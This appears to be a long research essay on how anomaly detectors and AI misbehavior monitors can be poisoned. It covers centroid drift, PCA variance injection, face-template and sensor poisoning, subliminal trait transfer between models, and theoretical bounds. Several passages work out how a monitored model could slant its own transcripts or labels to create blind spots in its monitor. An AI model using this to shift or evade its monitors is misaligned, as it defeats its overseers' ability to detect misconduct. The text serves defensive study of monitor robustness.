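$$D = \frac{v}{1-v}.$$

Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement under the best attack approaches this limit but never exceeds it. The limit is 0.053 radii for an attacker with a 5% share, 1 radius at 50%, and 9 radii at 90%. The window length $n$ affects how quickly the center approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. An attacker with a 5% share who needs to move the center by a tenth of a radius can therefore expect to fail, however long the attack lasts.

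When the attacker supplies a high share of the new examples, the limit is too far away to matter. With a 90% share and a window of 1,000, the center moves one radius after about 1,180 new examples, of which about 1,060 are the attacker's. That is not many more than the 1,000 that an attacker with full control would need. As the share $v$ approaches 1, the limit grows without bound and the formula reduces to $D = i/n$.

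### When the model writes the pool

The share counts only examples that push the center toward the target, whoever wrote them, so a monitored model that writes nearly the whole pool does not automatically have a share near 1. If the model pushed with 5% of its transcripts and did its other work normally, it would face the same limit of 0.053 radii, because its ordinary transcripts would pull the center back.

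But the theorem's security guarantee depends on ordinary examples that the attacker cannot influence. If one model writes all the examples, only its tasks and habits keep its average output from shifting. The detector does nothing to prevent a shift, so the protection depends on the good behavior of the model it is supposed to check.

The model could shift the center without producing extreme examples. Suppose its transcripts lie, on average, a tenth of a radius from the current center, always in the same direction. If the window holds 1,000 transcripts, the center moves one radius for every 10,000 transcripts, and no limit applies. A busy model could write that many in a day. Doing this deliberately would take some skill, since the model would have to stay ahead of a moving center it cannot see.

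This kind of drift could also happen by accident. If each version of a model overstated its results slightly more than the last, a detector that learned from each version in turn would come to treat each new level of exaggeration as normal. It would still flag whatever was unusual for the current version.

Accidental near misses are a smaller concern. Suppose agents retried blocked actions until something got through, and 2% of all accepted transcripts ended up at the edge of the ball on the same side. The center would shift by at most about 0.02 radii, and the ordinary 98% would keep it from moving further, provided they did not drift as well.

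### False alarms as a warning

The limit $v/(1-v)$ assumes that the detector keeps accepting ordinary examples while the center moves. In reality, some of them would fall outside the shifted ball. The detector would stop learning from those examples, so they would no longer pull the center back, and the attack would speed up.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule. If the detector rejects more than a fraction $\alpha$ of ordinary examples, it stops and returns to its original center. With this rule, and if ordinary examples are spread evenly on both sides of the center along the attack direction, the expected displacement satisfies

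$$D \;\le\; \frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $v = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 0.5\%$, this gives 0.058 radii, only slightly more than 0.053.

The formula understates how much the rule helps when the share is large. At a 90% share, it allows a displacement of about 9. But once the center has moved more than two radii, the new ball no longer overlaps the old one, and the detector would reject every example that used to be normal. The rule would have taken effect long before then.

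This works only if someone can tell which rejected examples were ordinary. If a developer tested the detector only on the model's recent output, false alarms would not rise when the output and the center drifted together. Old examples that the developer had already checked would reveal the shift, but they would also raise alarms after a legitimate change in the model.

### How far the center had to move for real attacks

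To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and ran 20 known exploits (inputs that take over a vulnerable program) against a virtual network. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. With the radius set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the exploits lay outside the ball by only 0.06 to 0.18 of its radius.

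An attacker would therefore need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Simulated attacks closely matched these predictions. For the farthest exploit, which was predicted to need 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. For the nearest, it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

When the attacker supplied all new traffic to a detector with 250 stored examples, replacing between 2% and 35% of them was enough. The center moved about half as fast as the simple window formula predicts, partly because the attacker had to send real requests rather than choose arbitrary points in space.

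The short distances matter more than the speed. No exploit required moving the ball by even a fifth of its radius, though a full radius seems the natural distance to test, and full memory adds little protection at such short range. Nobody knows how far sabotage or deception would lie from a model's normal work in a detector's representation. A developer could measure this distance with staged examples and then calculate the critical share, $D/(1+D)$, before using such a detector.

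The Purdue dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* derives similar estimates for three other detectors. DBSCAN and LOF judge an example by how crowded its surroundings are, and a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data.

### Three weeks of extra network traffic

Small additions to the training data also undermined a more complex detector, which Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied in *ANTIDOTE*. It monitors an internet provider's long-distance links for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The detector treats variation along the top few directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic lies outside them.

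The attacker prepares by sending junk traffic along the route of the planned flood. This makes the volume on that route vary more, so PCA starts to treat variation there as normal, and the later flood no longer stands out.

On data from Abilene, an American research network, the detector originally missed 3.67% of simulated floods. After one week of junk that raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%, it missed 28%. The attacker knew only the current traffic on one link. An attacker with full knowledge of the network, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38%. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) earlier reported a miss rate of 24% for a 10% increase in traffic, and noted that letting PCA use more directions did not protect the detector.

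The researchers then spread the attack over several weeks. The detector retrained every week on the previous week's data, minus anything it had flagged. When the attacker increased traffic on the chosen links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

A sudden attack needed an 18% increase to reach the same 50%. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% in three weeks, so the gradual attacker finished at nearly the same volume. The gradual attacker's main advantage was that each step looked small. With slow growth, the detector threw out only about 5% of the junk each week. It threw out a much larger share at first when growth was 15%, but after a month that share had also fallen to about 5% because the detector had learned from the junk it let through.

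Rubinstein and colleagues used simulated traffic with no long-term trend for the multi-week runs because their six months of real data changed too much for the PCA detector to work consistently from week to week. The simulation isolates the effect of the poison, but it cannot show how well a real operator would notice the attack among ordinary changes in traffic.

Two features made this detector easier to shift than a centroid with a fixed radius. It discarded all data older than a week, so no clean data from before the attack remained to counteract the shift. It also recalculated its alarm threshold from the same poisoned data, so the attacker could change the threshold too, which a fixed radius prevents.

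### A face template that grows

A biometric system can be poisoned with even fewer examples. Some phones that unlock by face recognition update the user's template, the stored numerical description of the face, after a successful unlock, so that they still recognize the user despite beards, glasses and aging. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) studied an attacker who has one photograph of the user and physical access to the camera. The attacker presents a series of altered faces that lead from the user's face to the attacker's own, each close enough for the system to accept. These faces gradually shift the template until the system accepts the attacker without any disguise.

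The attack worked in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts when the attacker knew the neural network behind the system, but in only about 15% when the attacker had to practice on other networks.

Ten examples can be enough because a template may hold only a few images, which corresponds to a very small $n$ in the centroid model. A system could require a closer match to update a template than to unlock the phone, but Lovisotto and colleagues found that current systems generally use one threshold for both, so that templates keep up with changes. Any face that unlocks the phone can therefore also change which faces will unlock it later.

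This attack would also get past the false alarm rule. Kloft and Laskov's ball has a fixed size, so it has to stop covering some old points to cover new ones. But a template that adds new images without deleting the old ones can accept the attacker and still recognize the user. In the experiments, the system's normal error rates hardly changed.

Lovisotto and colleagues found a different warning sign, which is that an attacker's updates keep moving in the same direction while ordinary updates scatter. A check on the direction of successive updates caught over 99% of attacks after two poisoned images. It had some trouble telling attacks from legitimate changes that also move in one direction. When set so that its two error rates were equal, the check missed 7% to 14% of attacks and blocked the same percentage of legitimate updates.

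The false alarm problem would probably be worse for a monitored model, because releasing a version that writes longer answers or giving an agent a new tool changes thousands of transcripts in the same direction at once.

### Two studies of a water plant

Industrial systems provide the best evidence that a detector can resist gradual poisoning, although a follow-up study weakens that evidence. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) used data from a small water treatment plant built in Singapore for security research. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs normal sensor readings well and strange ones badly, so a large reconstruction error sets off an alarm.

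The attacker controls one sensor and might, for example, report a low water level in a full tank so that the plant overfills it. To prepare, the attacker feeds in readings that move gradually toward the false ones, and the detector retrains on those that raise no alarm. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains.

Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten recorded attacks by poisoning a detector's training data. They could not hide any at full strength, but they could hide weakened versions of four from a detector that watched only two signals. Adding two related signals to the detector prevented this for three of the four. Halving the alarm threshold prevented it for the fourth, which had been too weak to set off the original alarm even without poisoning.

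They attribute this to the physical links between the signals. If water flows into a tank, the level has to rise, so a false level reading contradicts the accurate flow reading. They also suggest that a network with few parameters would struggle to learn a false pattern without getting worse at modeling normal ones.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reports largely the opposite result. Kravchik and colleagues simulated seven of the attacks on the same plant's data. A simple method that moved step by step from normal readings toward the false ones hid six of the attacks, whether the detector read short or long stretches of data. It hid the seventh only when the detector read very short stretches.

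For two of the attacks, this detector used the same four signals that had blocked poisoning in the earlier study, so related signals cannot be the whole explanation. The training settings also differed, and the later study simulated the attacks because the true readings during the recorded ones were unknown. Given these differences, the earlier result is a weak basis for trusting autoencoders in general.

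The later study is more useful for its comparisons within one setup. Some changes to the detector made poisoning much harder:

- Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 increased the amount of poison the attacker needed and made many attempts fail. On this plant's data, the threshold could go down to 0.05 without causing false alarms.
- Reading longer stretches of data also raised the cost. Hiding one attack took a single poisoned sample when the detector read two time steps at once, and 32 samples when it read 30. Detection accuracy (F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms) fell only from about 0.85 to 0.83.
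- Two detectors with different reading lengths were harder to fool together. In a test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 samples for one detector alone, 5 for the other, and 62 for the pair.
- A limit on the network's output meant that it could never learn to expect readings beyond a certain range. On artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could eventually get any attack accepted, except those that this limit ruled out.

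In the centroid model, the threshold has such a large effect because a smaller radius both puts the target farther outside the ball and shortens each step the attacker can take. If the target is 1.2 from the center and the radius is 1, the center has to move 0.2, or 0.2 radii, and the attacker needs about 17% of the data. If the radius is 0.5, the center has to move 0.7, or 1.4 radii, and the attacker needs about 58%. A smaller radius also causes more false alarms, and a chatbot's transcripts probably vary too much for a ball as tight as the water plant allows.

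### From sensors to transcripts

No published experiment seems to have tested gradual poisoning on an anomaly detector that learns from a language model's transcripts. The protections above that would carry over more easily to this setting are keeping the alarm threshold fixed, requiring a closer match before adding a transcript to the training data, and running two detectors that read different lengths of a transcript.

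The water plant's independent signals are harder to reproduce. The attacker there controlled one sensor, and the others still gave accurate readings. In a transcript, the model writes the plan, the actions and the summary, and can keep them consistent with one another. Records the model did not write, such as a log of which files changed, are more like an independent sensor.

The amount of poisoned data needed is also less of an obstacle for a monitored model. Kravchik and colleagues found that the attacker often needed more poisoned samples than the original training set contained. They consider this a practical obstacle to the attack, since a long attack leaves time for operators to notice and for the plant to change. A monitored model can produce that much text in its normal work, although it would still lack information about the detector and memory between runs.

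## When the detector shares weights or activations with the model

An outsider could attempt any of the attacks described so far, because they work only through the examples in the training data. A monitored model can have a closer connection to its detector. The developer may have trained both from the same initial weights, called a base model. Anthropic, for example, had Claude review Claude's own transcripts. An activation probe is even more closely connected, because its input is the monitored model's internal state.

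If the detector shares weights with the model, training it on the model's text might change it in ways that nobody could predict by reading the text. If the detector is a probe that reads the model's activations, this sharing matters most when the probe has few labels, because it then learns whatever is easiest to find in those activations.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's traits from text unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining answers without showing it the instruction about owls.

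Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) gives the main results for GPT-4.1. Students mentioned the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favorite. The preference also transferred through computer code. Students of a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

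*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences also transfer through eight new kinds of task, but unevenly. When the task was summarizing text, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

A fondness for owls is harmless, so it matters more whether complicated behavior can transfer. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teachers and students that shared a base model.

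| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Comparison | Student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts letters accurately | Answers to ordinary instructions | 27.3% correct before training | 59.8% correct |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences | 0.0% in French for male names | 23.5% in French for female names |
| Cheats at chess by hacking the game | Number sequences | 10.9% of games before training | 58.3% of games |

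In the French experiment, the student acquired part of a backdoor without seeing a name or a French word. However, in both the French and chess experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible tokens at each position. A transcript preserves only the one token the teacher wrote, which contains much less information. Letter counting transferred through written text alone, and so did a version of the French backdoor, though the backdoor took 4.5 million number sequences.

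### The theorem behind subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. In plain terms, if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step toward any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher.

The idea fits in a few lines. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by $\Delta$, while the student still has the original ones. Let $J_x$ describe how the network's output on an input $x$ responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J_x\Delta$. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to the average of $J_x^\top J_x \Delta$. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two:

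$$\Delta^\top\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x^\top J_x\big]\, \Delta \;=\; \mathbb{E}_x \lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

An average of squares cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's training did not change its outputs on these inputs. The argument does not depend on what the inputs are about, so deleting every mention of owls might not stop the transfer.

The theorem covers only small steps, and it gives their direction but not how much of a trait will transfer. It also requires both models to start from the same weights. Otherwise, $J_x$ and $\Delta$ would describe two different networks, and the product could be negative.

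Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, repeated a small demonstration that Cloud and colleagues devised. It uses two copies of a network that start from the same random weights. Each has ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and some spare outputs with no meaning. One copy, the teacher, learns to recognize digits. The other, the student, learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognizes digits well above chance, although its training included no digits.

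Removing a forbidden word from the training data can do little to stop a student from learning to prefer it. In Madl's experiments with language models, the student's probability of giving a company's name rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40 on average, even though Madl had excluded the name from everything the student trained on. The student had learned the preference from words that the model represents similarly. Paraphrasing the prompts in the training data is also unreliable, since students in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) often acquired the trait anyway.

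### How closely the models must match

In the original experiments, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation in which a trait corresponds to a direction in the teacher's activations, and pushing a model along that direction makes the teacher's unrelated text easier to predict. The effect was strongest when the text and the direction came from the same model, but it also appeared between two versions of OLMo 3, one for following instructions and one for extended reasoning. A detector built from another version of the monitored model therefore probably counts as sharing its base.

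Traits can sometimes transfer between models with different bases. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer of this kind. It also discusses "phantom transfer", in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a judge filters out any answer that hints at the trait, yet the trait can still reach students with other bases. Later work attributes this to faint hints that the filter missed, which people and language-model judges can often find by reading the data. Deployment transcripts resemble these varied answers more than lists of numbers, so a developer should not assume that a different base blocks all transfer.

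Transfer also depends on training settings. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition whose size depends on a number called the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues traced the peak to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the smallest additions transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. To refine a detector cheaply, a developer would also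 choose a small addition and a large pool of data.

More encouragingly, Nief and colleagues found that whether a student expresses a trait can depend on the prompt it sees. In one experiment, a student trained under Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) named wolves 50.4% of the time under the same prompt but 12.9% of the time with an empty one, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. A detector that reads transcripts under its own instructions might therefore not express a trait it acquired under different ones.

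### Imitating transcripts and classifying them

In the number experiments, the student learned to produce the teacher's text, whereas a detector normally learns to classify text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a typical design, in which the developer replaces the model's next-token prediction layer with one that outputs a verdict (a classification head), then fine-tunes the model on labeled transcripts.

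The theorem does not cover this case, because a detector training on a transcript takes the monitored model's text as its input and the label as its target. With squared error, the training step is proportional to the average of $J_x^\top (y_x - s_x)$, where $s_x$ is the detector's score and $y_x$ is the label. The teacher's change $\Delta$ does not appear unless the labels depend on the monitored model. The digit demonstration used nearly the reverse of the detector's setup, since the teacher supplied the targets and the inputs were random noise.

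No one appears to have published an experiment on a classification head that learns from teacher-written text with labels from another source. One could fine-tune two detectors on the same transcripts and trusted labels, one built on the monitored model's base and one on an unrelated base. If only the detector with the shared base became less likely to flag conduct the model favors, that would be evidence of a hidden effect. Until someone runs such a test, subliminal learning gives little reason to distrust a detector whose labels come from people or an unrelated judge. Chains and markers can still mislead such a detector if it also trains on its own predictions.

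An earlier training stage can still involve imitation. A developer may first train the detector's base model to predict raw transcripts, so that it adapts to their style, then add the classification head. The first stage is the same kind of training as in the number experiments. It might pass on a tendency to hack, for instance, although nobody has shown that a model with that tendency also judges hacking more leniently.

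The monitored model can also influence the detector through the labels, if it or a closely related model provides them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judge with a hidden bias chose one answer from each pair, and a neutral student trained on those choices acquired the bias, even though each choice contained only one bit of information.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect with scores. A small student model wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored them. The student learned only from its own attempts and the scores. Transfer of the judge's preference was statistically clear in 17 of 46 valid experiments, but it was small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. When the judge came from a different model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer.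 Neither study tests a classifier, since the students learned to generate text, but both give reason to avoid using the monitored model's relatives as labelers.

Judges can favor related models even without any hidden signal. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures similarity by how much two models' mistakes overlap, and finds that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures how strongly judges favor student models trained on a related model's text. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge itself had written the training text, 8.9% when a model from the same series had, and 2.8% when a model from a different series had. These judges rated the quality of answers, so the figures do not show how often a related judge would excuse misconduct.

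### Probes that learn from unlabeled activations

Current production probes, like Alfano and colleagues' probe, learn from labels, which prevents most of the problems described here. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a supervised probe worked well on activations where unsupervised probes failed.

The unsupervised probes could track irrelevant inserted words because contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe only to give confident probabilities for "yes" and "no" that add up to one. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any such probe can be turned, without changing the loss, into one that sorts the questions by an arbitrary feature.

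We can do this by replacing each probability $p$ with $1-p$ on every question where the probe and the arbitrary feature disagree. If the probe gave "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.2, it now gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The pairs add up to 1.1 and 0.9, so both sums differ from 1 by 0.1 and incur the same penalty. The confidence penalty also stays the same if it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, as in the corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues used.

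One of their experiments produced something close to a blind spot. The task was to identify a text's topic, and the prompt included example answers from a character named Alice, who answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, though the probes did fairly well on other topics. Two simpler methods mostly avoided the error. An agent's transcript likewise often contains the agent's own account of its conduct, such as a claim that the systems it is attacking are simulated. An unsupervised probe might track that claim instead of what the agent did.

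Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to ignore crude distractions such as inserted words but still confuse a model's knowledge with the beliefs of characters it simulates. Internal Coherence Maximization, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaces the yes-or-no consistency rule with a search for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. The labels must also obey simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a math problem cannot both be right. The method matched training on true labels at checking math solutions and spotting common misconceptions. This is a large improvement, but it still depends on the desired concept being prominent in the model.

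Canavan and colleagues' tests partly support the forecast. They measured how well various probes and prompting methods picked the correct solution to a math problem. Adding a note that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation generally lowered it by less than 5. They also tried an earlier remedy, which groups similar activations and adjusts each group separately to remove distracting features, but it did not change their conclusions.

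In another of their tests, which is closer to misbehavior detection, probes had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones when the available training examples were 99% or 100% safe. Only one method exceeded an AUC of 0.75. It trained a probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. The probe never trained on the commands, so nobody could have influenced it through them. It reached 0.67 on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so the approach may depend on a capable model.

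None of these experiments involved a model that was trying to mislead a probe, and Canavan and colleagues explicitly leave that possibility aside.

### A detector from another model family

The obvious remedy is to build the detector on a different base model. This removes the shared starting point that the theorem requires and probably reduces a judge's bias toward related models.

However, unrelated detectors can have the same weaknesses. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that all the monitors it tested, and the model they were protecting, relied heavily on how explicitly a request was worded. The monitors therefore mostly flagged requests the model would have refused anyway, and missed many politely worded ones it would have answered. Training on reworded requests reduced the problem but made the monitors somewhat worse on harmless text. A developer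 who changes the base model should still check whether the new detector misses the same cases as the old one.

The main drawback of using a separate detector is losing access to the monitored model's internal states. A monitor that reads only text can detect a motive or a hidden influence only if some sign of it appears in the text. A developer could run the transcripts through an unrelated model and train a probe on that model's activations, much as Alfano and colleagues ran other models' transcripts through Beam. But those activations would show how the second model processes the text, not what the first model was computing when it wrote it.

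It is unclear how much this access helps. Alfano and colleagues' probe beat a text monitor built on a much larger model, but the two differed in more than their access.

Building the detector on a different model family helps a text classifier or a judge more than a probe. Text classifiers and judges never see the monitored model's activations, so they lose no internal access, though the developer may have to accept a weaker model or share confidential transcripts with a competitor. A probe would lose that access. It would also gain less, because the monitored model's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained, so subliminal learning has no shared weights to alter. For a probe, it matters more that the labels come from people or from an unrelated judge.

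## How much influence is enough to create a blind spot

Published poisoning attacks need anywhere from 0.1% to about 15% of a detector's new training data. The detectors differ, which explains part of this range, but a percentage also captures only one of four ways to measure influence:

- **Share** is the fraction of the pool that the attacker controls.
- **Number** is the absolute count of the attacker's examples.
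- **Placement** is how precisely the attacker can choose where those examples lie relative to the target and the trusted labels.
- **Knowledge of the seed set** is how much the attacker knows about the examples with trusted labels.

A monitored model can produce a large number and a large share of the unlabeled examples, but it places them poorly and probably knows nothing about the seed set. The table compares three attacks on these measures.

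| Measure | Wrong label for one image (Carlini) | Backdoor in an image classifier (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | Shifted anomaly detector (Kloft and Laskov) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share | Often succeeds at 0.1%, usually at 0.5% | Usually succeeds at 0.2% | 5.5% to 15.2%, depending on the exploit |
| Number | 50 to about 600 images at a 0.1% share | 100 to 200 images | Grows with the number of stored examples |
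| Placement | 0 to 7 successes in 8 attempts with the same 50 images | Marked images must still get the right label | At the edge of the normal region, toward the target |
| Knowledge of the seed set | Without it, half of attempts succeed at a 1% share | Not needed | No labels to know, but the attacker knows the center |

A larger seed set did not reliably stop the backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of labeled images, and the attack's success rate showed no consistent trend and stayed above 70% in every case.

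Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker knows the detector's center, since anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate it. A monitored model generates that traffic, but a single run has access to only the small part it generates itself.

### The Kearns and Li limit

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how large a malicious share any learning method can withstand. In their model, an attacker replaces a share $v$ of the training examples with anything at all, including false labels. A method that has to keep its error rate down to $e$ can succeed only if

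$$v < \frac{e}{1+e}.$$

For an error rate of 1%, the malicious share has to stay below about 0.99%.

A counting argument shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 99 of 10,000 training transcripts are malicious, and an agent deletes log files in 1% of real traffic. The 9,901 honest transcripts then include about 99 deletions, all correctly labeled "misbehavior". The attacker's 99 transcripts also show deletions, but are labeled "benign". The same data could have arisen if deleting logs were harmless and the attacker had supplied the "misbehavior" labels. Whichever label a method gives to deletions, it is wrong in one of these two situations, on 1% of traffic.

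The two sides balance when $v = (1-v)e$. Solving for $e$ gives $v/(1-v)$, the same expression as the limit on how far an attacker can move a centroid detector.

Kearns and Li's limit doesn't transfer directly to a detector with an unlabeled pool. Someone who controls only unlabeled data cannot write false labels and has to get the detector to assign them. Their model also contains no trusted examples. A developer who had a few trusted labels on deleted log files could use them to break the tie.

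### Why average error can hide a blind spot

The limit applies to error averaged over all traffic. If a behavior makes up 0.01% of traffic, missing every case of it lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, for example from 99% to 98.99%. A detector with a guaranteed error rate of at most 1% could miss every case of 100 such behaviors and still meet the guarantee.

Testing on random transcripts would be unlikely to reveal the drop. The developer would need about 4 million trusted labels for a 0.01-point difference to be twice the standard error, and about 30,000 random transcripts just to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of the behavior.

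An attacker also needs fewer mislabeled examples to hide a rarer behavior. A behavior that occurs in 0.01% of a million transcripts appears about 100 times, so by the counting argument above, 100 mislabeled cases balance the correct ones. If the misconduct is as rare as what Anthropic found, which was seven runs among 481 million transcripts, seven mislabeled cases would be enough. The attacker needs more if training gives extra weight to trusted harmful examples, as it does for Alfano and colleagues' probe.

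### When self-training provably helps

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* gives a more encouraging guarantee for self-training. The guarantee depends on expansion, which lets correct labels spread within a class, and separation, which keeps them from crossing into another. Two examples are neighbors if permitted alterations could turn them into the same example.

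Expansion means that for any small enough part $V$ of class $i$,

$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge c\, P_i(V),$$

where $P_i$ measures the share of the class, $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is $V$ together with its neighbors, and $c$ is the expansion factor. Separation means that permitted alterations would change the true label of only a small share $\mu$ of examples.

If the starting classifier mislabels less than a third of each class and $c$ is greater than 3, the new classifier's error satisfies

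$$\text{Err}_{\text{new}} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}_{\text{start}} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

In this formula, $c$ is the smaller of the expansion factor and $1/\bar a$, where $\bar a$ is the starting classifier's error rate on its worst class. With $c = 6$, perfect separation and a starting error of 5%, the new error is at most 2%.

Self-training helps here because correct labels outweigh wrong ones nearby. Expansion ensures that any group of mislabeled examples has correctly labeled neighbors with at least $c-1$ times its weight. A classifier that has to give neighbors the same label therefore does better by correcting the mistakes than by spreading them.

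Carlini's chain violates the separation assumption because the true label changes between two adjacent blends. But fifty blends in a pool of 50,000 images raise $\mu$ by only 0.1 percentage points at most, which raises the error bound in the example from 2% to 2.24%. The theorem still guarantees an accurate classifier, but that classifier can mislabel the target.

A new kind of misbehavior can violate the expansion assumption even without an attacker. If it resembles no other misbehavior, it has no neighbors in its class beyond itself, so its expansion factor is 1 and there are no correctly labeled examples nearby to correct a wrong label. A detector that misses half of all misbehavior fails the condition on the starting classifier, even if misbehavior is so rare that the detector's overall error is below 0.1%.

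A backdoor can satisfy both assumptions. The marked transcripts in the pool are benign and correctly labeled. The marked misbehavior that the detector later misses was never in the pool, and the theorem covers only examples from the distribution the pool represents.

The survey *Self-Training* describes a related result for linear classifiers, which include the simplest activation probes. Given a suitable starting point and enough unlabeled examples, self-training finds the true classifier with fewer labeled examples than ordinary training needs. These results depend on how the data are arranged, which is hard to check. The deep-network study's evidence for expansion comes from generated images, and nobody appears to have tested whether transcripts have the same property.

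### Learning from mostly untrusted data

A seed set gives the developer trusted examples, which the Kearns and Li model lacks. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced semi-verified learning to study how much a small trusted set can help. The learner receives a few verified examples from the true distribution and a large dataset in which only a share $\alpha$ of the examples come from that distribution. The rest can be anything, and $\alpha$ can be well below one half.

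Without the verified examples, a learner could not tell which data is genuine. If half the data were fake, for example, the fake half could be an exact copy of the genuine half, shifted by a large distance. The learner could still produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate, because fake examples that resemble genuine ones can bias the answer only slightly, and those that look very different form their own clusters, which the learner can separate out.

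The verified examples then determine which candidate is right. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among 1,000 candidates takes about three times as many as choosing among 10.

This approach gives a less accurate answer. Charikar and colleagues prove an error bound of roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ for estimating an average, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the genuine data and $\alpha$ is the genuine share. If that share falls from 50% to 1%, the bound grows about sevenfold. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, which made the final answers inaccurate too. The approach could still work with far fewer verified examples than the data has dimensions. That would suit activation probes, whose inputs have thousands of dimensions.

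A misbehavior detector may not meet the conditions for these guarantees:

- The verified examples have to come from the true distribution. Staged misbehavior often doesn't, and the rarest misconduct may be missing from the seed set altogether.
- A substantial share of the pool has to be genuine. If a monitored model slightly slanted every transcript, $\alpha$ would be zero, and the theory would offer no protection.
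- The genuine data must not vary too widely in any direction. The general results also require a convex loss, which has no misleading local minima. Training a linear probe with cross-entropy satisfies this second requirement, but fine-tuning a language model does not.

The guarantee also applies to the overall answer, so it has the same weakness as a limit on average error. A real kind of misbehavior that makes up 0.01% of the data has little effect on an average, and a method that separates out unusual clusters might discard it as fake.

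### Share or number

The theoretical limits above depend on the attacker's share of the data, but experiments on language models suggest the number of examples can matter more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

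The effect varied somewhat with model size. Charts in Anthropic's summary of the study show that with 250 documents, the backdoor appeared later and more weakly in the smallest model than in the others. With 500 documents, models of all sizes behaved similarly.

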